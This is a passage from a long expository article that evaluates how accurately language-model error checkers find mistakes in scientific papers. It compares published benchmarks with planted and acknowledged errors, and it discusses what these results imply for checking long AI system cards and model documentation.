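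The checker also found a factual error that didn't contradict anything else in the paper. The paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs, when the true number is about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the correct number must have come from its training. Catching such errors is useful, but these flags are harder to verify because the reader has to look outside the paper.

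### How far to trust the 83%

To measure precision, the authors examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and somewhat more if false flags cluster in certain papers.

How Bianchi and colleagues chose their papers matters more than how many they chose. Their results section describes the sample as "60 randomly selected papers", but they drew it only from papers with at least one flag marked substantive. Based on the shares they report for each venue, about 27% of the 2,500 papers had such a flag. Nobody checked any flags in the other 73%.

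The selection could have raised or lowered the measured precision. A paper with a serious error may have careless authors and therefore more genuine small errors, which would raise precision. It may also contain more difficult mathematics, which could lead the checker to raise more false flags and so lower precision. Papers outside the selected group account for roughly 70% of all flags. The study has no data on how many of those flags were correct, but if the share were only 60%, to take a hypothetical figure, precision for the whole collection would be about 67%.

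The people who confirmed the flags also wrote the study, so they had an interest in the checker doing well. They divided the papers among themselves at random. They saw the checker's explanation of each supposed mistake, and it is easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to find the flaw in it. The coders whose work was used to test statcheck, by contrast, had finished checking their articles years earlier. The counterexample to the theorem shows that at least some of the reviewing was thorough. Still, 83% is the developers' estimate of their own tool's precision, and outside experts might have been stricter.

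Most of the false flags described in the paper came from unusual notation or from optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page images into text. In one case, OCR dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the checker lost track of the indentation in some pseudocode and paired an "else" with the wrong "if". According to the paper, such cases were fairly easy to spot from the checker's explanations.

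The study also reports that errors rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, an August 2026 news report, repeats these figures as counts of objective errors, but they are counts of flags. NeurIPS also didn't require authors to put appendices in the main PDF until 2024, so the later documents are longer. To test whether length explained the rise, Bianchi and colleagues reran the checker on only the first ten pages, and the number of flags still rose. The papers may be getting worse, but the researchers didn't measure precision separately for each year, so they can't rule out that newer papers attract more false flags.

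The paper is slightly inconsistent about how often the checker can fix the mistakes it finds. According to the abstract, it can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies. The body of the paper covers 240 confirmed mistakes. The checker suggested fixes for 207 of them, and 157 of those fixes were correct, which is 75.8% of the suggestions but 65.4% of the mistakes.

### Serious errors and errors in tables

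A confirmed error may not matter much. The human reviewers rated 86 of the 263 confirmed errors as substantive, and the model rated 76 of them that way.

| | Human: substantive | Human: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Model: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

They agreed on 225 of the 263, or 86%. Two raters assigning the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 57%, so the model's rating is informative. But a reader who checked only the flags the model marked substantive would miss 24 of the 86 errors that the humans considered substantive. One of these was a corollary's false claim that the product of two matrices of a certain type is always of the same type. According to the paper, human reviewers also disagreed with one another about which errors were substantive, so their ratings are not a fixed standard.

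The table leaves out the 53 false flags, and the paper doesn't report how many of them the model had marked substantive, its most serious category. The precision of the substantive flags is therefore unknown. This matters because the model raised at least one substantive flag against 36.0% of the papers from TMLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 23.8% of those from ICLR.

Reviewers judged 27% of the 316 flags to be serious errors, 56% to be real but minor errors, and 17% to be false. The share of serious errors is probably lower in the whole collection, because the 60-paper sample included only papers with a substantive flag.

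The categories of flags also limit what the study can show about system cards, which contain many tables and hardly any proofs. Formulas and proofs accounted for 54.0% of the flags, ordinary text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and cross-references for 5.3%. The sorting rules don't explain the low share for tables and figures, because the model had to put a flag that fit several categories under tables and figures if that was one of them. Tables and figures produced about 0.43 flags per paper. A system card has far more tables than a typical conference paper, so it could produce more of these flags, but the average of 4.66 flags per paper across all categories can't be used to estimate how many.

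### "Clear errors" in nearly every article

A checker can also flag almost every paper without finding much. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the full texts of articles from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. He asked the models whether each article contained "any clear errors in the design or application of its research methods" and told them not to mention potential errors they were unsure about.

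The results below pool the eight journals. They exclude articles with no clear yes or no, which make up about a quarter of DeepSeek's.

| Model | Yes or no answers | "Clear errors" | Range across journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 98.9% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33,921 | 88.9% | 58% to 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 79.7% | 58% to 86% |

Thelwall then looked at the claims for 30 articles. Some were wrong. Others correctly identified minor errors, such as "increasing" written for "decreasing" or a missing decimal point. Only two claims of methodological error were plausible, and he found both too complicated to be sure about. He describes the check as ad hoc, so it can't give a precision figure, but its results are hard to reconcile with clear methodological errors in 80% to 99% of articles.

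Thelwall's main question was whether each article had been retracted (withdrawn by the journal). When he gave the models the full texts, they wrongly answered yes 55 times and correctly answered no almost 49,000 times. Changing only the question took them from almost never answering yes to almost always doing so.

Gemma and the GPT-5 checker flagged about the same share of papers, so that share can't be used to compare them. People confirmed most of the GPT-5 flags they checked, but very few of the methodological errors reported by Thelwall's models.

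### Why the counts differ so much

The instructions determine what counts as an error and how sure the model should be before reporting one. Thelwall asked about research methods, on which reasonable people disagree, while Bianchi and colleagues restricted their checker to errors that have a definite correction. YesNoError included spelling and grammar but still flagged only 3.3% of the papers it checked. Many more papers than that must contain a typo, so the figure reflects how the tool selects and reports problems more than how many papers contain errors.

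A yes-or-no question about a whole document also magnifies small error rates. Suppose that an article makes 200 correct statements and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If a model judges 99% of statements correctly and its mistakes are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of reporting at least one error in a 500-statement document that contains none. Almost every long system card would therefore get a flag, so the developer or reader would have to look at the individual flags to learn anything.

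Results also depend on the model. With the same prompt and journal (*Humanities*), Gemma reported clear errors in 97% of articles and GPT OSS in 58%. Models also differ in which mistakes they find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of 100 planted errors, and all of them together caught 93.

The first pass can flag more doubtful cases if a second pass checks them. Suppose the first pass produces ten flags, of which four are correct, and the second pass keeps 90% of the correct flags but only 20% of the false ones. On average, 3.6 correct flags and 1.2 false ones remain. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, but the second pass discards a tenth of the real errors that the first pass found. These numbers are invented, because Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many flags their second pass removed. Without that number, nobody can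 tell how much of the 83% is due to the second pass and how much to GPT-5 or the narrow instructions.

The second pass also can't remove errors that both passes share. If OCR has dropped a square root sign, the formula will look just as wrong the second time. This may be why conversion errors were so common among the remaining false flags. Giving the second pass an image of the original page would probably help more than having the same model recheck the text.

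### Agents that go beyond the text

In 2026, researchers increasingly used agents that can run code, look up sources and compare a paper with its data. These agents can find errors that a consistency check can't, but their failures are harder to interpret.

Qazinform describes an analysis by SAI Labs of 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had accepted for oral presentation in 2026. Agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two of the claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight. This doesn't mean that most of the claims were false, since an agent can also fail because the paper omits a setting, the agent lacks the computing power, or it makes a mistake.

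The same report describes a case in which a disagreement did reveal real errors. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules, and its predictions kept conflicting with a reference database more than 75 years old. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but the conflicts led him to check the original literature. There he found that the database contained errors, some of them from measurements about a century old.

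The rate of complaints was similarly high in computational physics. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. The review also covers a test on 72 student research projects, in which agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests that an agent screening a system card would be better at finding a wrong total than at noticing that a reassuring conclusion doesn't fit the results.

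A paper's authors are often the best people to confirm a flag, because they know what they did. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes an agent-based checker that authors could use before submitting to ICML or to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Qazinform reported a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML, in which 35% said the tool had identified errors in their manuscripts and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. These researchers had less reason than the tool's developers to overstate its usefulness. But the percentages don't show how many false flags each researcher had to read to find a real error.

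An outside audit can lead to disputes over what counts as an error. In 2026, an anonymous audit used AI tools to examine 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality feature in debates about wealth taxes. According to Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution*, the audit listed 147 serious problems but concluded that none overturned a paper's core result. It classified 94 as "major contested choices" and the other 53 as defects. Zucman called it an "AI hit job". The auditors published their findings without the code or data, so it is hard for others to determine how many of the 53 defects are real.

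### Errors that nobody flagged

Running a checker on real papers can measure its precision, if independent people verify the flags, but not its recall. The 19 papers that GPT-5 didn't flag may be free of errors, or they may contain errors it missed.

Bianchi and colleagues therefore ran a small separate test with planted errors. They took five papers that members of their team had written and made three altered copies of each, adding six errors per copy, for 90 in total. Some errors were simple, such as a wrong citation or a miscalculation, while others required advanced mathematics. They ran the checker three times on each copy, and it found 60.0% of the planted errors on average.

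Recall was 66.7% for formulas, 61.9% for tables and figures, 55.9% for text and 53.8% for cross-references. The small gap between formulas and tables suggests that the low share of table errors in the published papers wasn't mainly due to the checker overlooking them. Machine-learning papers may contain more mistakes in their formulas than in their tables. But 90 errors in five papers are too few to support firm conclusions about differences between categories, and the authors chose the errors themselves.

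Combining the two tests gives a rough estimate of the true number of errors. If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags per paper are correct and the checker finds 60% of all errors, the average paper contains

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 errors.

This assumes that precision is the same for papers outside the sample of 60, and that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The second assumption is especially doubtful because authors and reviewers have already removed many of the obvious mistakes from a published paper, so those that remain may be harder to find.

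A human audit can reveal some of the errors that a model misses, but people also make mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparison in which an agent and a human audit covered the same 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A third check resolved the disagreements, about 48 claims, and found errors on both sides. It couldn't reveal mistakes on which the agent and the human had agreed.

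## Controlled tests with planted and known errors

To measure how many errors a checker misses, researchers need papers in which they already know where some of the errors are. Some researchers plant errors in papers that seem sound, while others collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake.

Researchers who plant errors choose the type of error, how obvious it is and how many each paper contains, and they can run the checker on an unaltered copy for comparison. This measures the checker's recall for the chosen types of error. A test with acknowledged errors measures recall on mistakes that real authors made and overlooked, but only on those that somebody noticed and that were serious enough to correct. Precision is harder to measure with either design, because papers also contain errors that nobody has listed, and a flag that matches no listed error may still be correct.

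### Errors that authors acknowledged

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a collection of 91 acknowledged errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The collection draws on withdrawn preprints and on papers criticized on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. It includes only recent papers whose authors explicitly admitted the error, and only errors that a reader could find without outside data. Of the errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were reused or manipulated images, and only 18 were mismatched values between text, tables and figures, the type that matters most for a system card.

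OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags matched one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second and found 10.1% of the errors.

The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision. Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match an acknowledged error as false, and 76 of the 83 papers have just one acknowledged error. A checker that raised five correct flags on such a paper, one of them for the acknowledged error, would score 20%. But precision was probably still low. When experts reviewed the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on four of the papers, they found only one real unacknowledged error, a surface area given in square centimeters instead of square meters.

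In one of its false flags, o3 reported a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per liter) but listed 0.2 M in its recipes. Both numbers are right, because the low figure is the concentration in the final mixture and the high one is the concentration of the acid before the chemists added it. A checker could easily make the same kind of mistake with a system card that correctly gives different scores for two checkpoints of a model.

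To find out whether length was part of the difficulty, Son and colleagues also gave the models only the page with the error on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose by 13.5 percentage points and its precision by 4.7, while o3's recall rose by 8.5 points and its precision by 3.7. The test covered 36 cases and left out equations, proofs and any error that spanned several sections, so it doesn't apply to contradictions between distant pages. The gain in precision also depends on knowing which page to show, because checking a whole document one page at a time would produce false flags on the other pages too.

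Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, got much better results from the same model, o3. They took 245 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a critical error, and asked each model they tested to list up to five critical problems per paper. o3 found the acknowledged error in 48.2% of the papers.

The difference probably has several causes. About half of the 245 papers were in mathematics, where o3 is strong. On SPOT, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs when given four attempts, but none of the duplicated images. The papers in the larger collection also date from 2007 to 2024, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although Zhang and Abernethy consider it unlikely that models memorize individual papers. Many authors had also described their error only vaguely,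 so a loosely related flag could count as a match. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether a flag matched the author's explanation. For o3's flags, Gemini found a match in 80.4% of papers and o3 itself found one in 50.2%. The 48.2% counts only matches that both accepted.

Gemini and o3 disagreed as much about precision. On average, Gemini judged 55.0% of o3's flags on a paper to be real problems, o3 judged 36.9% to be real, and both accepted 29.5%. No person checked these judgments, so they mainly show how much a precision figure can depend on which model judges the flags.

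### A test with 357 planted errors

These tests used models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are much better. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors instead. They produced 713 pairs, each made up of a machine-learning paper and an inserted error that a model has to identify and locate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues point out that *FLAWS* doesn't grade errors by severity or measure false flags on unaltered papers, both of which their own benchmark does.

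They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, none longer than 20 pages and all newer than the training data of the models they tested. They planted four types of error:

- numerical errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts;
- mathematical errors in formulas;
- citation errors, which misreport what another paper found;
- general errors, which range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body.

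Each of the four types of error came in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version, making 12 errors per paper. These were split across three copies of the paper, four in each, and a fourth copy was left unaltered. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

These are three of the numerical errors:

| Severity | Original | Altered | Evidence of the error |
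|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | A constant of 360 | 370 | The paper gives 360 in two other places |
| Clear | About 200 times faster, from 13 hours to 4 minutes | 13 hours to 6 minutes | 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes |
| Blatant | 14 dwarf galaxies, in the abstract | 140 | The body and a table have 14 |

All three are the kind of mistake that a consistency check of a system card should find.

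A panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether a review had found an error. One of the researchers also made 132 of these decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates below may be slightly too high.

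### Numerical errors by type of system

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems. Six were single calls to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model tested separately on a short and a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the long one used almost 6,000 words to explain what to check. Two more systems used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and read files, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available AI reviewers. The last was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with required checks done by code.

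The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found. Each field has 45 numerical errors, so finding one more raises the share by about two percentage points.

| System | Numerical, astrophysics | Numerical, machine learning | All types, astrophysics | All types, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 55.8% | 55.6% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
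| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13.3% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 79.5% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 79.1% | 84.4% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 57.8% | 57.8% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 42.2% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 91.1% | 86.7% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
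| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53.3% | not tested | 40.7% | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 6.7% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The best systems found about nine in ten numerical errors, which is encouraging for checking system cards. The two small models at the bottom of the table, trained specifically to review papers, found almost nothing.

With the short prompt, the best and worst of the three large models were 48.6 points apart on astrophysics and 52.8 points apart on machine learning. For numerical errors alone, the gaps were 67 and 76 points. Part of this difference comes from how the models interpret the task. The short prompt has no instruction to check numbers, and a referee's report can be good without any arithmetic. With the long prompt, which includes that instruction, Gemini found 57.8% of the numerical errors in both fields. The overall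 gap shrank to 24 points on astrophysics and 30 on machine learning, which is still large. A result for "an LLM checker" is therefore not very informative unless the model and prompt are specified.

Subtle numerical errors were harder to find than blatant ones. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. General errors showed a different pattern. On the machine-learning papers, nine systems found an average of 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included results that don't fit the methods and references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, both of which are worrying faults to miss in a safety report.

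### What running code adds

Claude Code runs on Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing the two gives an idea of what tools contribute. With the long prompt, Claude Code found 41 of the 45 numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. The model alone found 34 of 43 (two errors have no recorded verdict), a rate 12.0 percentage points lower. On the machine-learning papers, Claude Code's advantage was only 2.2 points, well within the margin of error. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning papers had fewer numerical statements to check.

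Their additional results cast doubt on this explanation. With a medium-length prompt of 471 words, the gain was larger on machine learning (11.6 points) than on astrophysics (2.2 points), the reverse of the earlier result. The four gains average 7 points. Tools probably help, but with 45 errors per field it is hard to tell how much, or with which papers.

Code may not be the main reason for the gain. Claude Code with the long prompt wrote only 21 multi-line scripts for the 60 copies of the astrophysics papers. It also worked in several steps, so it could reread passages, and rereading alone may have turned up some of the errors.

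With the short prompt, Claude Code ran no scripts and found fewer numerical errors than the model alone. With either prompt, it could have downloaded the cited papers to check the citation errors, but it never did. Skepthical, which is required to download cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. If a checker is supposed to run code or consult a source, its designers should make that step compulsory.

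Skepthical's numerical check works as follows:

1. Two models from different companies read the paper separately. Each lists numerical statements to verify, along with a quotation that contains the number.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both lists agree.
3. A third model sees the quotation without the number that the first two reported, and reads the number again.
4. Fixed code performs one of eleven checks, such as adding up a table column or comparing the abstract with the body.
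5. Another model reads the whole paper for errors that the code can't find, such as a quantity with different values in distant sections.

The first four steps resemble Pleunes's method for p-values, in which a model finds the numbers and ordinary code recalculates them. They protect well against a model that misreads or invents a number. Even so, on astrophysics Skepthical found no more numerical errors than a single call to GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt. Of the 36 it found, 27 were in the report from its numerical check, and the rest came from other parts of the system. When the check missed an error, it was mostly because it had never selected the statement in question, so deciding which numbers to compare was evidently harder than comparing them.

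Skepthical's overall lead also depends on which prompt GPT-5.5 was given. On astrophysics, Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 by 9.3 points when GPT-5.5 had the long prompt, but by only 1.7 points when it had the medium-length prompt, a difference that could easily be chance.

### False flags on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues report low "false-positive rates". Every system except the two small models was below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, most were below 10%, but the three large models with the long prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% and 4.0%.

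Each percentage is the share of a system's flags on the 15 unaltered papers in a field that were clearly false, not the share of correct statements that were flagged. For Skepthical, that was 3 of 106 flags (2.8%) on astrophysics and 4 of 99 (4.0%) on machine learning. The figure is close to one minus precision but not equal to it, because the remaining flags include any ambiguous ones as well as the correct ones.

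A checker can improve by giving readers fewer false flags to deal with, even as the share of its flags that are false rises. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false. The share of false flags therefore rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

The method for identifying false flags is a bigger problem, because models did most of the judging. GPT-4.1 first extracted the definite claims from each review, leaving out tentative ones. Panels of models then judged the citation and general flags. For numerical flags, GPT-4.1 wrote a calculation and a program ran it. For mathematical flags, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module, so Skepthical was partly used to check its own output.

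The three models that judged general flags often disagreed, with correlations between pairs of 0.32 to 0.58. Correlations were at least 0.90 on the panel that decided whether a review had found a planted error, which is understandable because that panel had a list of the right answers. Nobody compared the verdicts on false flags with a person's. When Bianchi and colleagues checked GPT-5's flags themselves, they rejected 17%, even though they had reason to be lenient. False shares of 3% or 4% therefore seem too low to trust until people have checked a sample.

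The differences between types of flag are easier to believe. For the stronger systems, the panels and programs rejected 3% of the general flags in each field, but 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. System cards have few formulas, so the high rejection rate for mathematical flags would matter less there.

The choice of prompt also involves a trade-off between detection and false flags. On astrophysics, switching from the long prompt to the medium-length one raised GPT-5.5's detection of numerical errors from 79.5% to 88.9%, but it also raised the share of false flags from 3.4% to 17.1%. The extra false flags were mostly mathematical.

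### Contradictions between abstracts and tables

A planted error is a fair test only if the reader has a way of finding it. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. He left the contradicting evidence in place and checked that each error was detectable. In one example, the abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the figure in the results is still 2.25. Other errors reversed a conclusion or described a chart as showing the opposite of what it shows.

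The two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When told to compare the numbers in the abstract with the tables, and the claims about figures with the figures, they found 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers from the text alone and 20% when it also had the figures, while Qwen found 1% and 3%.

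Pixtral's advantage may come partly from the test design, because Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92.1% of them. This rules out gross favoritism in the judging, but Pixtral may still be good at finding the kinds of errors it proposes.

These models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall of 0.4% on SPOT, while several systems in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues found most of the comparable errors. The low overall rate is therefore not a good indication of what a current checker can do.

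System cards are full of charts, so it matters how figures affect error detection. Both of Alharbi's models found fewer errors when they had the figures as well as the text, and neither reliably caught errors visible only in a figure. In half of the text-only reviews, they described figures they had never received. On SPOT, most models also did better without the figures, even on errors that didn't involve any. The exceptions were the two strongest models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse without them. Better models may have begun to benefit from figures, but a checker that has to read scores off a bar chart still needs to be tested on that task.

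### Missing information

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In his first attempt, the models found the errors too easily, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. In another, he removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures.

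No system noticed that those last statements were missing, although a careful reviewer would ask about them. Across all the systems, seven errors went undetected, and all seven were deletions. This is expected, because a deleted sentence doesn't contradict anything else on the page the way an altered number does. Systems would have the same difficulty with a system card that leaves out a safety test.

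The best single system found 71 errors, and combining different systems raised the total to 93. But when Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the repeats added nothing. On SPOT, however, o3's recall rose from 18.4% with one attempt to 37.8% with four. SPOT's errors were harder for the models, so chance may have played a larger part in whether o3 found them.

Skepthical and Claude Code also seem to complement each other. On the astrophysics papers, whether one found a numerical error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If they are truly independent, then with detection rates of 80.0% and 91.1% the two together would find

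1 − 0.200 × 0.089 ≈ 98%.

Combining checkers also combines their false flags. Litvak didn't measure these, but he counted comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found 52. Some of the other comments may well be correct, since the papers had faults of their own, but nobody has checked.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

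Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. When a researcher changes a number in the abstract and leaves the rest of the paper alone, the abstract clearly contradicts the body. A real author may repeat a wrong number at every mention, which leaves no contradiction to find. Natural errors have also been missed in proofreading and often in a journal's review, checks that planted errors never went through.

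Qwen2.5-VL-72B was tested on both known and planted errors. It found 0.4% of the acknowledged errors in SPOT. With only the text, it found 11% of the errors that Alharbi planted, and with the figures it found 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison is rough because SPOT covers ten fields and contains many faulty proofs and doctored images.

Changing one mention of a number and leaving the others is a realistic way to plant an error, because authors often update a figure in one place and forget another. This is probably how Reuel and colleagues came to report both 10 and 12 interviews.

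Planted errors can also be unfairly hard to find. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues had a model change the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269. As evidence that the new number is wrong, they cite the abstract's unchanged total of about 290,000. A difference of 10 is too small to show in that rounded total, so no reader could know that the row is wrong unless the paper prints an exact total somewhere. Their validation program confirmed that each edit changed the text and that the document still compiled, but not that the error was detectable. Some of the errors counted as missed may therefore have been impossible to find.

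The results give little support for the suspicion that models, which plant most of these errors, plant the kinds that models are good at finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine-learning papers, but with the short prompt it found 11.1% of them, the lowest share of the three large models.

Measured recall also depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of each type, and Litvak sampled evenly from his categories, but real errors don't come in equal shares. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, 18.2% of the citation errors, and 61.3% of all errors. At the same rates, recall would be 73% in a document where nine in ten errors are numerical and the rest concern citations. Litvak considered estimating the real mix by running a checker on ordinary papers and scaling up the count in each category according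 to how often the checker misses such errors. He notes that this fails for any category where the checker misses every error, because the count to be scaled up is zero.

Acknowledged errors are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them and the author had to concede them. Most are serious enough to prompt a correction or withdrawal. A wrong digit in a table is a more likely fault in a system card, but it seldom leads to either.

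### From 13 pages to 200

The papers in these tests are short. The median length in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues was 13 pages for astrophysics and 9 for machine learning. Alharbi drew his main sample from papers of up to 40 pages. Zhang and Abernethy's collection has a median of 14 pages and includes a 136-page paper, but they don't report results by length. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212 pages, about 16 times the astrophysics median.

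The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of pages, because a document with *n* figures has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of figures. A short paper with 200 figures would have 19,900 pairs, while a report 16 times as long, with 3,200 figures, would have about 5.1 million. The figures in almost all of these pairs are unrelated, but a checker has to recognize the few pairs that should agree. Skepthical's numerical check failed mainly at choosing what to check, even in papers of 20 pages or less.

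Some systems also have fixed limits that would lower recall on a long document. Skepthical checks at most 13 statements against their cited sources, however long the paper is. The Stanford reviewer reads only the first 15 pages. Zhang and Abernethy allowed five flags per paper, so a checker could find at most a quarter of the errors in a report with 20. A developer could easily raise these limits, with some trade-offs, but the published scores come from systems that had them.

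The page-only test on SPOT suggests that even an ordinary paper is long enough to make a model miss an error on one page. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Splitting a system card into chapters would shorten the text, but a checker that reads one chapter at a time would miss a contradiction between the executive summary and a table 100 pages later.

A wrong figure can be easier to catch in a long system card, because the card repeats its main results. The figure may conflict with several correct ones, and the checker needs to notice only one of the conflicts. But a 200-page card also contains many more pairs of numbers that look as if they should match yet differ for a reason, which may be explained in another chapter.

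## Audits of AI model documentation so far

The tests described so far were on research papers. Researchers have also audited AI documentation, sometimes tens of thousands of documents at once, but they mostly looked for missing information rather than contradictions.

### Counting what is there

The first large audit, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), searched 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for words typical of each standard section. It found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, an evaluation section in 15.4% and a section on environmental impact in 2.0%.

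Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to audit documentation. They drew up a weighted list of what developers should disclose, with safety tests and critical risks making up 45% of the total score. For each item, their software searches the web for relevant passages in system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then separately label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label determines the item's score.

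Rating 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behavior, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points.

Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing these scores with human ratings. They write that they validated the software on several types of model, but this shows only that it ran on them. A majority vote helps if the three models make different mistakes, but all three read the same search results. If the search misses a passage on page 150 of a system card, they will probably all vote "absent".

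It is also unclear which items the scores cover. The paper repeatedly gives the number of items as 23, but its table lists 36, with weights that add up to 100. A consistency check should flag this discrepancy.

Even accurate labels would not reveal contradictions. A system card with two conflicting figures for how often a model refuses harmful requests could still receive the top score for detail. Tests of software that rewrites cards have the same problem. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a model reorganize 48 Hugging Face cards and checked for lost or invented content. The model could pass this test while copying every contradiction in the original cards.

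### A common format for test results

Comparing scores from different documents is difficult because every source reports them differently. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a standard format and have started a public collection of results that use it. Each record describes one test run and has up to five parts:

- the source, including whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test;
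- the model's name and how the tester accessed it;
- the settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of its answers;
- the results, including the scale and whether a higher score is better;
- optionally, the individual questions and answers.

Converters translate the logs of three widely used testing programs into this format, and volunteers add results from leaderboards and papers. Software checks that each record has the required fields and data types before it enters the collection. It doesn't check whether the score is correct, so a contributor who typed 70.7 instead of 70.6 would get no warning.

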